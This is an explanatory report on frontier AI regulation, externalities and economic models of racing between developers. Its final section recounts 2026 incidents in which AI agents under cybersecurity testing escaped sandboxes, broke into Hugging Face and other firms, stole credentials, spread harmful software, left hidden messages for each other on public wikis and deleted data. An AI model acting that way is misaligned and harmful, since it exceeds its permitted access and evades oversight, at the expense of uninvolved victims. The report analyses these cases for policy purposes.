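# AI developers, binding safety rules, and the risks that deployment puts on others

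## What binding rules are, and what it means to put risk on others

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Since 2023, legislators in the United States and the European Union have written rules that require these companies to assess their models for dangerous abilities, publish safety plans, report incidents or admit outside inspectors. The companies have opposed some of those rules, accepted others and asked for a few. Economists have studied the problem underlying these disputes for a century. A developer earns the revenue from a release, while part of the harm a bad release can do falls on people who never bought the model and own no share of the company.

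The main companies are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, and xAI (founded by Elon Musk, maker of Grok). Much of their lobbying runs through trade groups, so a company can stay silent about a bill that its trade group opposes. The Computer & Communications Industry Association represents Amazon, Google and Meta, and Tech:NYC represents those three and Microsoft in New York. TechNet and the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, also take positions on bills.

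### Costs that fall on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose it and is not included in the product's price. Suppose a factory releases waste into a river. A filter would cost the factory $100,000 a year. Without it, 2,000 households downstream each lose $200 a year in medical bills and spoiled fishing, or $400,000 in total. The filter would produce a net saving of $300,000 a year, but the owners have no financial reason to buy it because they would pay for all of it and receive none of the benefit. Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?* that firms in this position produce too much because they count only their private costs.

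Internalising the cost means arranging rules or payments so that the factory bears it. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of the harm. The factory buys the filter if the tax on its waste is $400,000, but pays the tax and keeps polluting if it is only $60,000. If the filter cost $600,000, the factory would pay even the full tax and keep polluting, which a ban would not allow. On Pigou's reasoning, continued pollution is the right outcome in that case, because prevention would cost more than the damage.

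Ronald Coase suggested in 1960 that the parties might instead bargain. Each household could put $50 towards the filter and save $200. Helbling writes that such a deal needs clear property rights, cheap negotiation, and no uncertainty or hidden information. AI meets these conditions poorly. The people a model may harm live in many countries, and most do not know that it may harm them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers also know things outsiders do not, such as what went wrong during development and how a model performed on internal tests.

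Much of what a developer puts on others is a chance of harm, so the relevant measure is expected cost, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A one per cent yearly chance of a $40 million spill costs the households $400,000 a year on average, the same as the steady leak. But if the factory's owners have only $5 million to lose, their expected loss from lawsuits is only $50,000 a year, and the $100,000 filter again looks too expensive. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes.

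An AI failure is an externality when it harms someone other than the developer or its customers. A law firm can cancel its subscription if a chatbot invents court cases, but a hospital that never used a model can't do that when the model helps a criminal break into it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt strangers, and argues that market forces add to the pressure for care mainly where customers are the victims. Bengio and colleagues reach a similar view of harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is sexual images generated of a person without consent, where the price of the product doesn't reflect the harm to the victim.

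Competition weakens care in some markets but not all. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to rival firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads the rival firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because others receive part of the value of its investment. Frontier developers also face pressure to release quickly, since a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful one.

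Deployment also benefits others, so a late release harms people who would have gained from the model, including people who would never have paid for it. A rule that delays releases therefore has to prevent more harm than the delay causes, and its opponents are entitled to ask for that comparison.

### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that trouble in one part of the system disrupts the rest and then damages the wider economy. The IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) bases its definition on externalities. Each bank manages its own balance of risk and return, but not necessarily the effects of its risk-taking on others. Under the guidance, an institution's systemic importance depends on its size, how easily others could replace its services, and its links to other institutions.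 AI can produce a similar kind of contagion when hospitals, banks and schools use products that run on the same model, because a fault in that model can reach all of them at once.

The EU's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a legal definition, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and sell the results.

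Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this definition places the danger within individual models, specifically the most capable ones, whereas finance researchers look for it in the connections between components. A modest model deep inside critical infrastructure could do more systemic damage than a very advanced one that few institutions use. The objection is strong if the law's purpose is to stop contagion, but weaker if the purpose is to catch new and dangerous abilities early, because those are most likely to appear first in the most advanced models.

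Many writers use "systemic risk" more loosely, to mean any danger to a whole society. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorts threats to entire societies or economies into 13 categories, including environmental harm and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues count effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks.

The 2026 intrusions by AI agents involved small-scale contagion, because failures in one company's testing reached other companies' computers. The legal meaning of "systemic risk" matters for the EU's duties. Most of the American disputes concern "catastrophic risk", a society-wide danger with a threshold of roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. These include the disputes over the laws of California, New York and Illinois, a Massachusetts bill, a proposed federal law to replace state rules, and a liability shield in Illinois.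 Anthropic's safety promises, the White House Accord and the companies' calls for limits on pace concern systemic risk only in the loose sense.

### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

A binding rule is a requirement that someone outside the company can enforce with a penalty, a court order or a refusal of permission. A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that a company can usually change or abandon on its own. The two can have identical wording. In Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies pledged to withhold models that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic acted in line with that pledge in April 2026, when it kept its Mythos model from general release. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, observes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and another company might have decided differently.

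The people at risk also have no part in such promises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the Seoul commitments as pledges by self-selected participants and finds that affected people have no way to contest what a frontier developer deploys.

A contract falls between a promise and a law. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets out a sequence in which a company first publishes who has the power to stop a release, then signs a contract that gives an outsider that power, and finally a law makes the arrangement last. A contract can bind the company that signs it, but not a competitor that refuses to sign. A law covers every developer in its jurisdiction, though it too may miss developers abroad.

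Whether a rule is binding is separate from how much it demands. For example, a law can require AI developers to publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond to them. If the law lets each developer choose what to promise in its framework, it is binding but may change little. A voluntary promise never to release a dangerous model demands far more, but only for as long as the developer keeps it.

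### Ways to make a developer carry risk

Legislators can choose among several instruments, and can combine them:

- Disclosure duties make a developer publish its safety framework or report incidents. Customers, investors and officials can then react, but publication by itself puts no price on harm.
- In an audit, an outside body checks whether a developer follows its framework or whether its models are safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) presents mandatory audits as a hedge against weak market pressure, and concedes that they could burden companies without a matching gain in safety.
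- Prior approval forbids a release until a public authority agrees to it, as with new medicines. The authority's delays and mistakes then become costs of their own.
- Limits on pace slow the growth of capability itself, for instance by capping the computation that a developer may use for training. They do little if rivals can ignore them.
- Liability lets injured people sue, so that a developer expects to pay for the damage it causes. It works poorly when victims cannot trace the harm or the developer cannot pay.
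- Compulsory insurance turns a possible future loss into a premium that the developer pays now. Because insured firms have less to lose from carelessness, the insurer has to monitor them, and Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that only a carefully designed mandate would achieve this.
- Taxes charge for a harmful activity or for something measurable that stands in for it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, caution that governments often cannot estimate the harm well enough to set the right rate, and that firms may treat the tax as a fee and carry on.

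Taxes, insurance and liability let the developer decide whether a release is worth the cost. Prior approval and limits on pace take part of that decision away from the developer. The case for them is strongest when the harm is irreversible or exceeds what the company is worth, because paying afterwards cannot make up for it. The main objection is that an authority that approves models needs specialists who understand them, and governments, as Faivre and Cen note, often struggle to outbid private companies for such people.

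### Which models the rules cover

Most of these laws apply only to the largest models, measured by the computation used to train them. The laws count the total number of floating-point operations over the whole of training. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. CSIS describes the unit as operations per second, but that would measure a computer's speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would take 20,000 chips about two months if each sustained 10^15 operations a second.

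| Law or bill | Training computation | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10^23 | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10^25 | The Commission can also designate smaller models |
| California S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 | At least $100 million in computing cost |
| California S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act, Massachusetts S. 2630 (a bill) | 10^26 | Developer's annual revenue of at least $500 million |
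| Michigan H.B. 4668 (a bill) | None | Over $5 million of computing on the model, and over $100 million across the developer's models in a year |

A threshold of 10^25 covers many more models than one of 10^26. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

Legislators like to use computation as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model can do. But it is only a rough guide to danger. Developers can now improve a model's results by using more computation when it answers a question, which a count of training operations misses. The EU's legislators expected the figure to become outdated. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve, and its *Article 51* page gives the Commission the power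 to make them.

### Why a company might oppose a rule, or support one

A company's public statement seldom settles why it opposes a rule. Seven explanations are plausible, and each implies something that its conduct can confirm or contradict:

- Lost time against rivals. A developer with this worry should object most to delays that fall on it alone, and much less to delays that bind every competitor.
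- Exposure to lawsuits. Here the fiercest opposition should be to liability clauses, and the company should welcome a legal shield even if new duties come with it.
- Compliance cost. Objections should fade when a bill asks only for what the company already does.
- Conflicting state rules. The company should then accept one federal law as strict as the state laws it replaces. Support for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, with no comparable federal standard would count against this explanation.
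- Doubt that the rule improves safety. A sincere critic can name the faulty provision, propose a better one and drop the objection once legislators fix it.
- Fear of losing to China. This gives a reason to resist rules that slow American developers, but hardly any reason to resist publishing a safety plan.
- Protection of profit. The company should oppose whatever costs it money and favour whatever costs its rivals more. This is the hardest explanation to isolate, since almost every other objection also saves the company money.

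Several of these can be true of one company at once, and a company that opposes one rule may support others. A developer may reject prior approval, accept disclosure and ask for audits, all based on a consistent view of what works.

A company's support for a rule needs the same scrutiny. A rule that writes large companies' existing practices into law requires little change from them and may keep smaller rivals out, which economists call regulatory capture. A company may also back a mild federal law because it would remove stricter state ones. CSIS finds that the state measures that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice. Legislators may have picked practices that companies had already shown to be workable, or companies may have let through only the rules that required little of them. Similarly, OpenAI's 2023 call for the licensing of powerful models could have been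 a sincere warning or a way to keep newcomers out. A company's lobbying and conduct once a rule could delay its own releases are better evidence.

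## Why competing developers move faster than they would together

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much rivalry speeds up AI development. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the speed three AI developers choose when each acts alone with the speed they would choose together. The model covers a "takeoff period" in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research. The period begins with a system that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

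### Computing power, capability and hazard

In the baseline, each developer uses 50 per cent of its computing power for research that makes models more capable, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does. Research needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast, but better models also speed it up. With these shares, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and half of the progress happens in roughly the last three months.

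Cutting research delays the finish less than one might expect, because the developer reaches the later stages with more computing power. A developer that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 per cent finishes after 22.1 months.

The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. By catastrophe, Gan means losing control of a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Part of the hazard comes from using a model of a given capability, and this part builds up every month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with each step of progress. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both parts. A year of this research at the baseline share cuts all later hazard to about 36 per cent of its former level.

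The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the probability is 75 per cent.

Gan's central quantity, the "value of a month" (V), is the amount by which H falls when research slows just enough to finish one month later, with a fall of 0.01 counted as 1 per cent. Delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also exposes people to existing models for longer. At full speed, the added knowledge lowers H by about 10.8 per cent and the added exposure raises it by about 2.6 per cent, so V is roughly 8.3 per cent a month. At very slow speeds, V is much smaller because safety knowledge has already removed most of the hazard.

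### When a developer stops speeding up

A catastrophe wipes out every developer's payoff, whoever caused it. If none occurs, each developer keeps the value of its own business, and one of them also wins a prize, the profit from commercial leadership. An earlier finish improves a developer's odds of winning. Four numbers determine how hard it races:

- N is the number of developers, here 3.
- r is the discount rate, 0.25 per cent a month. It measures the gain from receiving the same payoff a month sooner.
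- k (κ in Gan's notation) is the strength of the contest, 0.075. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^k, so a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.
- p (Gan's π) is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake, 0.5.

Suppose one developer finishes a month earlier. It gains 0.25 per cent from the earlier payoff and k(N − 1)p/N, or 2.5 per cent, from better odds of the prize, a total of 2.75 per cent. Its extra speed adds V/3 to the danger facing each of the three developers, but it counts only the danger to itself. It therefore keeps speeding up until V/3 reaches 2.75 per cent. Multiplying both sides by three gives Gan's rule for racing developers:

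V = Nr + k(N − 1)p = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month

Under a common rule, all three developers move together, so none gains a lead and speed no longer helps a developer win the prize. The developers also weigh the full hazard. They would then stop where V = r, which is 0.25 per cent a month. A racing developer accepts a month's delay only if it removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule would require.

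### Racing against a common rule

| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

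One developer's restraint reduces the risk far less than the common rule does. If only one developer cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This fall is 27 per cent of the reduction under the common rule.

Developers move faster when racing than under the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each disregards the danger it adds to the others. Gan removes these two causes one at a time. If the prize is awarded by a lottery that ignores speed, the probability of catastrophe falls to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers still compete for the prize but each counts all the danger from its own research, the probability falls to 33 per cent. Removing the competition as well then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the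 gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large.

Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed probability of 25 per cent:

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Value of a month when racing | 8.3% | 1.7% |
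| Share of the gap due to the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

A tax or liability rule that made each developer fully account for the danger to its rivals would close 61 per cent of the gap in the baseline and 80 per cent in the lower-hazard case, even with no limit on speed.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. The race continues as before, because each developer still gains as much from going faster. Audits could lower the risk by leading developers to do more safety research. But if every developer raises its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, racing risk falls only to 53.6 per cent, because they respond by raising capability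 research to 75 per cent. With the same safety share, a common rule lowers the risk to 4.1 per cent. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

### What the numbers rest on

The racing figures of 18 months and 75 per cent are inputs to Gan's model. They come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The proposal offers them "for the sake of example" and expresses high uncertainty about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and chose k to produce that split. The model's results are the outcomes under other arrangements, such as the common rule.

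This way of setting k is a weakness. In the lower-hazard case, the same procedure implies a k of about 0.01, so a one-year lead improves a developer's odds by only about 12 per cent. There is no obvious reason for the market's reward for a lead to depend on how dangerous the technology is, so the two values can hardly both be right. It would be better to base k on data about how long leads last and how readily customers switch. If the full-speed probability is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of k fits the assumed racing speed. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10 per cent, but they don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should make the probability higher.

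The benefit of the common rule depends heavily on safety research. If safety knowledge did not accumulate, delay would only prolong exposure, and developers would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. The 69-month result also assumes that safety research still follows the same square-root relation after its share of computing power has fallen more than 800-fold. The 12-month version requires a much smaller change and still cuts the probability from 75 to 47 per cent.

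The model fixes safety effort and assumes that developers earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period. This distorts the result for higher safety shares. When developers put 25 per cent of their computing power into safety and 75 per cent into capability research, they have none left for customers. A company that pays for its chips partly from subscriptions couldn't do that, so the model probably exaggerates how far developers would offset extra safety work by racing harder.

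The common rule is the best one for the developers, but not necessarily for everyone else. Gan leaves out customers' gains from better models, which would favour a faster pace, and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry, which would favour a slower one. A companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), includes customers, but considers a single regulated developer without rivals. In that setting, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying new models. Customers give up about 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period.

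### Why sharing every discovery would slow the race

Gan's result on open source is that if every developer published its capability findings at once, they would all slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without any enforcement.

When findings are private, a developer that does more research gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier and a better chance at the prize. When all findings are public, its research advances every developer equally, so it can't get ahead. With three developers, its extra research brings the finish forward by a third as much as if all three did the same extra research, and adds a third as much danger. The developer therefore weighs time against danger in the same proportion as the whole industry would.

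Real releases differ from this in several ways. Companies usually publish after a delay, which gives them a head start. They also keep some research private, which restores the reason to race. Foreign rivals can use what companies publish, which Gan leaves out. The model also covers only loss of control, so it omits criminals who use published work to do harm. Publishing an old model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while keeping the methods for the next one secret would meet hardly any of the conditions.

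### What other models of the race find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an older, simpler model of why rivals cut corners. Several teams each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. If nobody knows anyone's ability, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, μ is how much ability matters compared with risk-taking, and e is "enmity", or how bad a rival's success is for a team. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and face a 50 per cent chance of disaster, while five teams face an 80 per cent chance. If enmity is halved, two teams choose full safety.

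Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team example with enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when teams learn about abilities, whether only their own or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

Gan's developers each have their own computing power, so an additional developer brings more resources into the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among firms trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. More firms still means more risk, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects that reaching the goal would,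 on average, leave it worse off. Staying out would not protect a firm from a disaster caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, this could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that binds every firm frees each one from the pressure to keep up.

The economists disagree about what one company's restraint can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm credibly commits to investing more in safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each developer's own business, and speed up if it is worth less. In the baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times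 as much, so rivals don't respond to a small act of restraint, although a large one slows them somewhat.

Developers in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep it, so they cannot reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment in response to each other. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits.

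Restraint can last without a law if the danger is high enough. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Moving together at the pace of safety can be stable if the hazard, averaged in a suitable way over a race, is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Racing is stable if that hazard is at most (1 − g)α. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 firms race, and above 1 all-out racing is no longer stable. Between the two limits, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

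Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range, with a hazard of 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. That loss of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make the leader race, even though both firms would do better if both slowed down. A law could help just by assuring each firm that the other will slow down.

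Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. When rivals see a model only after its release, a firm can build a lead before they react, so in the middle range a pact holds only if the lag is short enough. A duty to disclose the abilities of unreleased models could therefore slow a race even if it did not limit the pace of development directly. Armstrong and colleagues are more pessimistic about information because their teams choose only once, so a team can use what it knows to decide how much risk to take but cannot respond to a rival's restraint. Frontier developers release models repeatedly and watch one another closely, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's assumption. But there are more than two frontier developers, and Fudenberg and Koh's results do not show that a larger group could keep such a pact.

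Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger potential catastrophe need not make firms more careful. If a firm faces the same disaster whether it or its rival deploys first, the loss counts equally against both choices and cancels out. Tan proposes sharing the winner's prize and making whoever deploys unsafely privately liable for twice the loss that the disaster causes one player. No company could pay such a sum after a catastrophe, which is one reason for proposals that developers post a bond before release. The loss cancels out only if one firm's restraint leaves the total danger unchanged. In Gan's model, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, slowing down reduces the danger, so the size of the catastrophe does affect how firms act.

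There is little evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind led players in a short, simplified race to make unsafe choices. The researchers had not specified that analysis in advance, and the risks players took in the game endangered only themselves. The result supports the idea that trailing developers take risks with safety, but it does not show how they behave when others share the danger.

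### What delay costs outsiders

Firms can also move too fast without a race. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study when different parts of an economy should adopt a powerful new technology that may turn out to be harmful. Some users could not switch back after a disaster, so it is better to adopt gradually and learn whether the danger is real. Each firm adopts too early because it counts only the damage it would suffer itself. In their illustration, the initial chance of disaster is 20 per cent and the harm is between one and five times an industry's output. The best path then takes about 40 years to reach full adoption, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

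Such long delays depend on the damage being large and on people being able to learn about the technology without using it widely. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use may teach people how to use a technology safely. If so, waiting a long time means losing benefits and learning less.

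The strongest economic objection to slowing AI is that companies keep only a small part of the value of what they invent. Most of it goes to customers and to other firms that copy or build on the idea. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2 per cent of the total gain from innovation after the Second World War. Others therefore gained about $44 for every dollar an innovator kept. A developer deciding when to release a model ignores most of the gains to others, just as it ignores most of the harm to strangers. If the ignored gains were the only consideration, it would release too late.

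The estimate is an average over many industries and decades, and frontier AI may be different. When one developer delays a model, the public loses little if a rival sells a nearly identical one. A common rule is effective against a race because it delays the rival's model too, but customers then lose more because they have no close substitute.

Nordhaus's figure is not enough to settle the matter, because developers also bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe destroyed only the future benefits of AI, a developer that kept 2.2 per cent of those benefits would also bear 2.2 per cent of the loss. Apart from the effects of rivalry, it would then weigh speed against danger in the right proportion. The harm to others that a developer ignores is larger than the benefit to others that it ignores when a catastrophe would also kill people and destroy wealth that AI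 did not create. The ignored benefit is larger when failures are small and repairable and the product helps many people who pay little for it.

Gan's value of a month, V, gives a rough estimate of when delay is worthwhile. Suppose the finished technology is worth b a month to everyone, and a catastrophe would destroy L. Ignoring the benefits of intermediate models, a month's delay forgoes b and saves V × L, so it is worthwhile if L is greater than b/V. When V is 8.3 per cent, that threshold is about 12 months' worth of benefits. In the lower-hazard case, with V at 1.7 per cent, it is nearly five years' worth. If the full-speed probability is 10 per cent, Gan puts V at 0.63 per cent, and the threshold rises to about 13 years' worth. Human extinction would exceed all these thresholds, but a serious, recoverable accident might not reach any of them.

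Which externality is larger depends on how much danger an extra month removes, and so on what safety researchers can do with the time. It also depends on what outsiders lose by waiting that month, whether a foreign developer would supply the technology anyway, and how much a failure would destroy beyond the developers' own stakes. Any estimate of the danger of a catastrophe that has never happened is a judgment. Smaller failures are easier to assess because the victims can count their losses afterwards.

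## The 2026 agent intrusions: who bore the cost

During tests in the first seven months of 2026, AI models from four developers broke into outside organisations' computer systems. The models were running as agents, which are software that carries out many steps of a task with little supervision. The tests measured how well the models could attack computers, which developers need to know before deciding what protections a release requires. Testers switch off some of the safeguards in customers' versions to see a model's full ability. Outsiders then depend on the test environment for protection, and in these cases the environment failed to contain the models.

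### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other developers share. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on hacking problems, some of which may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face between about the 10th and the 13th, looking for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage.

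Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company made it public on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys to other systems). Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their own access keys, which left part of the work to them.

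AI companies' safety measures made the investigation harder. When Hugging Face's staff submitted records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff ran a freely downloadable model on their own machines instead.

At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on 19 July. Staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI knew nothing until after the attack was over. OpenAI's later timeline supports this, since the alert came three days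 after Hugging Face's announcement.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it, and the tests resumed because the people in charge of the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The public disclosure came eight weeks after the first sign.

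OpenAI already had a suitable precaution, software that monitors models' written reasoning for misconduct. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the software with hindsight. Even so, extending it to risky tests seems a small burden compared with the months of repair and delay that followed.

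Other organisations also had to deal with OpenAI's agents. The company found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in separate tests. According to the programmer Simon Willison's chronology of the intrusions (Willison, 2026), independent researchers revealed two more cases in September: an attack in May on RubyGems, a public library of software, and weeks of messages that agents had exchanged on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found unauthorised edits and hundreds of thousands of data queries.

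### One testing firm, four developers

The disclosed cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all arose in tests built by Irregular, a security firm. Machines that should have been isolated were connected to the internet. In August, OpenAI also reported a case from Irregular's tests.

Anthropic began checking its records after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three intrusions that Anthropic staff found on 23 and 24 July among 141,006 test runs. In one, the victim had the same name as the fictional target of an exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 copied credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used. In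 the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped after it wrote in its reasoning that the target was real.

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of these three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had not told them, they could not have claimed compensation or even known which credentials to replace.

A fourth case came to light in August, while Anthropic was gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September and said it had notified everyone affected. It added that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records.

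Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it called the intrusions closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. Its models had been told they had no internet access, and they repeatedly described the real systems as simulated. In September, after experiments on the recorded runs, Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had pursued the exercise recklessly. The revision matters for prevention because disconnecting a test from the internet doesn't correct a model's recklessness.

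Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company, after the news site The Information first reported the intrusion. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Fortune (2026) reports that it promised a full retrospective. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google told the victims and federal authorities but went public only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Google said it had not gone public earlier because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it recognised a real company.

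| Developer | Earliest disclosed intrusion | Who found it | When the developer learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 10 July | Hugging Face | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April | Anthropic | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Anthropic | August | 9 September |
| Meta | No date in its statement | Irregular | Late July | 5 August |
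| Google | May | Irregular | Late July | 18 September |

The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular said it told the relevant developers in late July. Meta and Google therefore heard at about the same time, but the public learned about Meta's case one or two weeks later and about Google's seven or eight weeks later.

Google's argument has some merit, since the victims knew and could protect themselves. But public disclosure also helps victims who have not yet been identified. Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had gone public, and the Wikimedia Foundation searched its sites after similar reports. A company that discloses suffers the embarrassment while others get most of the benefit, so companies left to themselves will tend to disclose too little.

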